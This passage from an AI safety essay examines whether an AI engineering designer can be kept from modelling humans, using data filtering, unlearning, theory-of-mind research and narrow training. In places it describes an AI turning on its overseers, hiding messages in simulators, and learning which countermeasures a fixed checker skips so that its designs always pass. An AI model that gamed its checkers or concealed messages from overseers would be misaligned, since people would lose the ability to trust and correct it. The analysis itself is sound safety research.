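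Shah also thought the restriction would help less as AIs became more capable. He mostly accepted that an AI somewhat smarter than people would be safer without human models. But he thought a far smarter AI with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about the people around it, and might do so quickly and then turn on them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the restriction forever. This is a good reason for developers to use the least capable AI that can do the job, and to stop using it once the design is finished.

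### Removing facts from a language model

Developers could try to keep the benefits of training on human text while leaving out the dangerous parts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, a program flagged every document with at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training set and 9 per cent of the set for a final phase. A milder filter used a second program to reconsider flagged documents in the final phase. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

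The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that hid the alternative answers, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing biology with about 300 million tokens of relevant text, which took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections that developers add after training. The experiments used harmless facts as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the models were much weaker than the leading ones.

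The filter did not stop models from using information put in front of them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the passages. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about models that can search online. A threat model would give a restricted designer information in the same way. An AI that had never read about bribery could still use a paragraph explaining how attackers bribe guards.

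Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in other sciences. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict a much larger AI.

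Removing knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, has been much less reliable. Rathi and Radford tested a leading method, RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of the forbidden subject. In the largest model, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to undo the removal of tokens as to undo RMU. O'Brien and colleagues tested another method, circuit breaking, which quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so the knowledge had evidently still been there. A developer who tried to make a general model forget people would therefore risk restoring that knowledge by accident while teaching the model engineering.

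### Understanding people is a general skill

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. When other researchers filtered out abusive text, their models sometimes became easier to trick into misbehaving. The developers of a restricted designer would want to remove something even more general, the ability to work out what others know, want and believe (theory of mind).

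In the standard test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone with theory of mind expects Sally to look in the basket when she returns, because she still believes the marble is there. The story contains only trivial facts, so a list of forbidden terms couldn't screen out the skill. People use it in novels and court records, but also in software manuals that explain what to do if you thought you had saved a file. A filter that removed every such passage might leave little besides equations, tables and measurements.

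In *How large language models encode theory-of-mind* (2025), Wu, Guo and colleagues found that altering as little as 0.001 per cent of a language model's parameters could make it significantly worse at theory-of-mind tests. The same changes also made the models worse at locating information in a text and at understanding language, so developers may not be able to remove the skill without damaging others. The parameters may simply help a model keep track of what it has read, which it needs for engineering specifications as well as for the stories in the tests. The experiment also doesn't show that the skill would remain impaired after further training.

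Current commercial filtering of training data has different aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, unnecessary personal data and content that is unsuitable for work. A model trained without personal data such as telephone numbers can still learn to model people.

However, one of Rathi and Radford's results might help with the whitelist. Their filtered models could still recognise medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones. After some training in refusing medical questions, the model with tokens removed from its training data refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. It was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so it seems to have recognised medicine mainly as unfamiliar text. A designer trained only on engineering might similarly notice that a question is unfamiliar and pass it to a person without understanding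 it. But this would work only while people remained an unfamiliar subject to the designer.

### Narrow systems compete with models that have read everything

Developers can avoid the filtering problem by not training on human text. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video. KataGo, trained on games it played against itself, and AlphaFold, trained on protein data, became extremely good at tasks that people can specify exactly.

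Designing a sensor network involves a wider range of work, because the designer has to combine physics, materials, software and manufacturing. Much of what engineers know about these subjects is in textbooks and reports. Garrabrant imagined giving an AI a good physics simulator and turning engineering problems into mathematical ones, but he didn't know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner.

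A general model, trained on human text, found the weakness in HAWK, and progress in such models led ARIA to drop its specialised AIs. As of 2026, the easiest way to get a capable AI engineer is therefore to start with a model that has already learned a great deal about people. Nobody has shown how much worse at engineering an equally large model would be if its developers had left information about people out of its training data.

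People might be able to divide the work by using a general model to turn engineering knowledge into simulators and exact tasks, then having a narrow AI search for designs. But the general model might put mistakes or hidden messages into the simulators, so people would have to check the simulators as carefully as they check a threat model.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions narrow knowledge as one way to limit an AI, but proposes removing its goals instead. The proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about. It could study human behaviour, so it could tell analysts which countermeasures they had forgotten. But its developers would have to prevent goals from emerging in an AI that knows how people think, and stop others from using its answers to deceive people.

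### Whether searching for attacks teaches an AI about attackers

Even if developers manage to train an AI without human models, having it search for the worst countermeasure to thousands of designs might give it practice at thinking like an opponent. Hubinger notes that an AI can't predict the best action for an agent without in some way searching for that action itself. A search for the worst countermeasure is a search for an opponent's best action, even if nobody mentions an opponent.

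OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Hubinger uses to illustrate a different proposal, gives some idea of what such practice can produce. Simulated players learned by playing against one another in a world of walls, boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the hiders' walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The hiders had learned nothing from people, but they were preparing for something their opponents hadn't done yet.

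In hide-and-seek games, hiders that locked the ramps won more often, so training strengthened the habit. Learning this doesn't require any idea of what a seeker wants or believes. The Go program KataGo also predicts its opponent's replies, but this doesn't let it guess why a person chose a move or what they might say about it afterwards. A restricted designer that picked up similar habits would be a better engineer and hardly more dangerous to its overseers.

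It would be more worrying if the designer learned to predict the checker that approves its designs. Suppose there are 1,000 possible countermeasures, and the checker tests 200 of them each time, always from the same 500. A design vulnerable only to the other 500 will always pass. After enough rejections, the designer may learn to produce such designs even if no one has told it that a checker exists. If the checker instead picks 200 at random from all 1,000 each time, a design vulnerable to just one countermeasure has an 89 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten tests.

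What the designer can learn also depends on who or what tests its designs. Testing by software shows the designer how that software behaves, while testing by human engineers may reveal their habits through the attacks they try or overlook. An AI attacker trained on human text could pass on some of the same habits. Developers could therefore keep people out of the training loop and run human mock attacks only on the finished design, as long as they don't feed the results back to the designer too often.

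No published experiment seems to have tested whether practice at worst-case search carries over to understanding minds. A small-scale test would be fairly easy. Researchers could train a model from scratch to find and repair weaknesses in simulated networks, then have it predict what a simulated character will do when an object has been moved out of the character's sight. If it did better than a model trained on ordinary engineering problems, it would have learned something about beliefs from worst-case search. A negative result from a small model would be less informative, since a much more capable designer might still learn what the small one couldn't.
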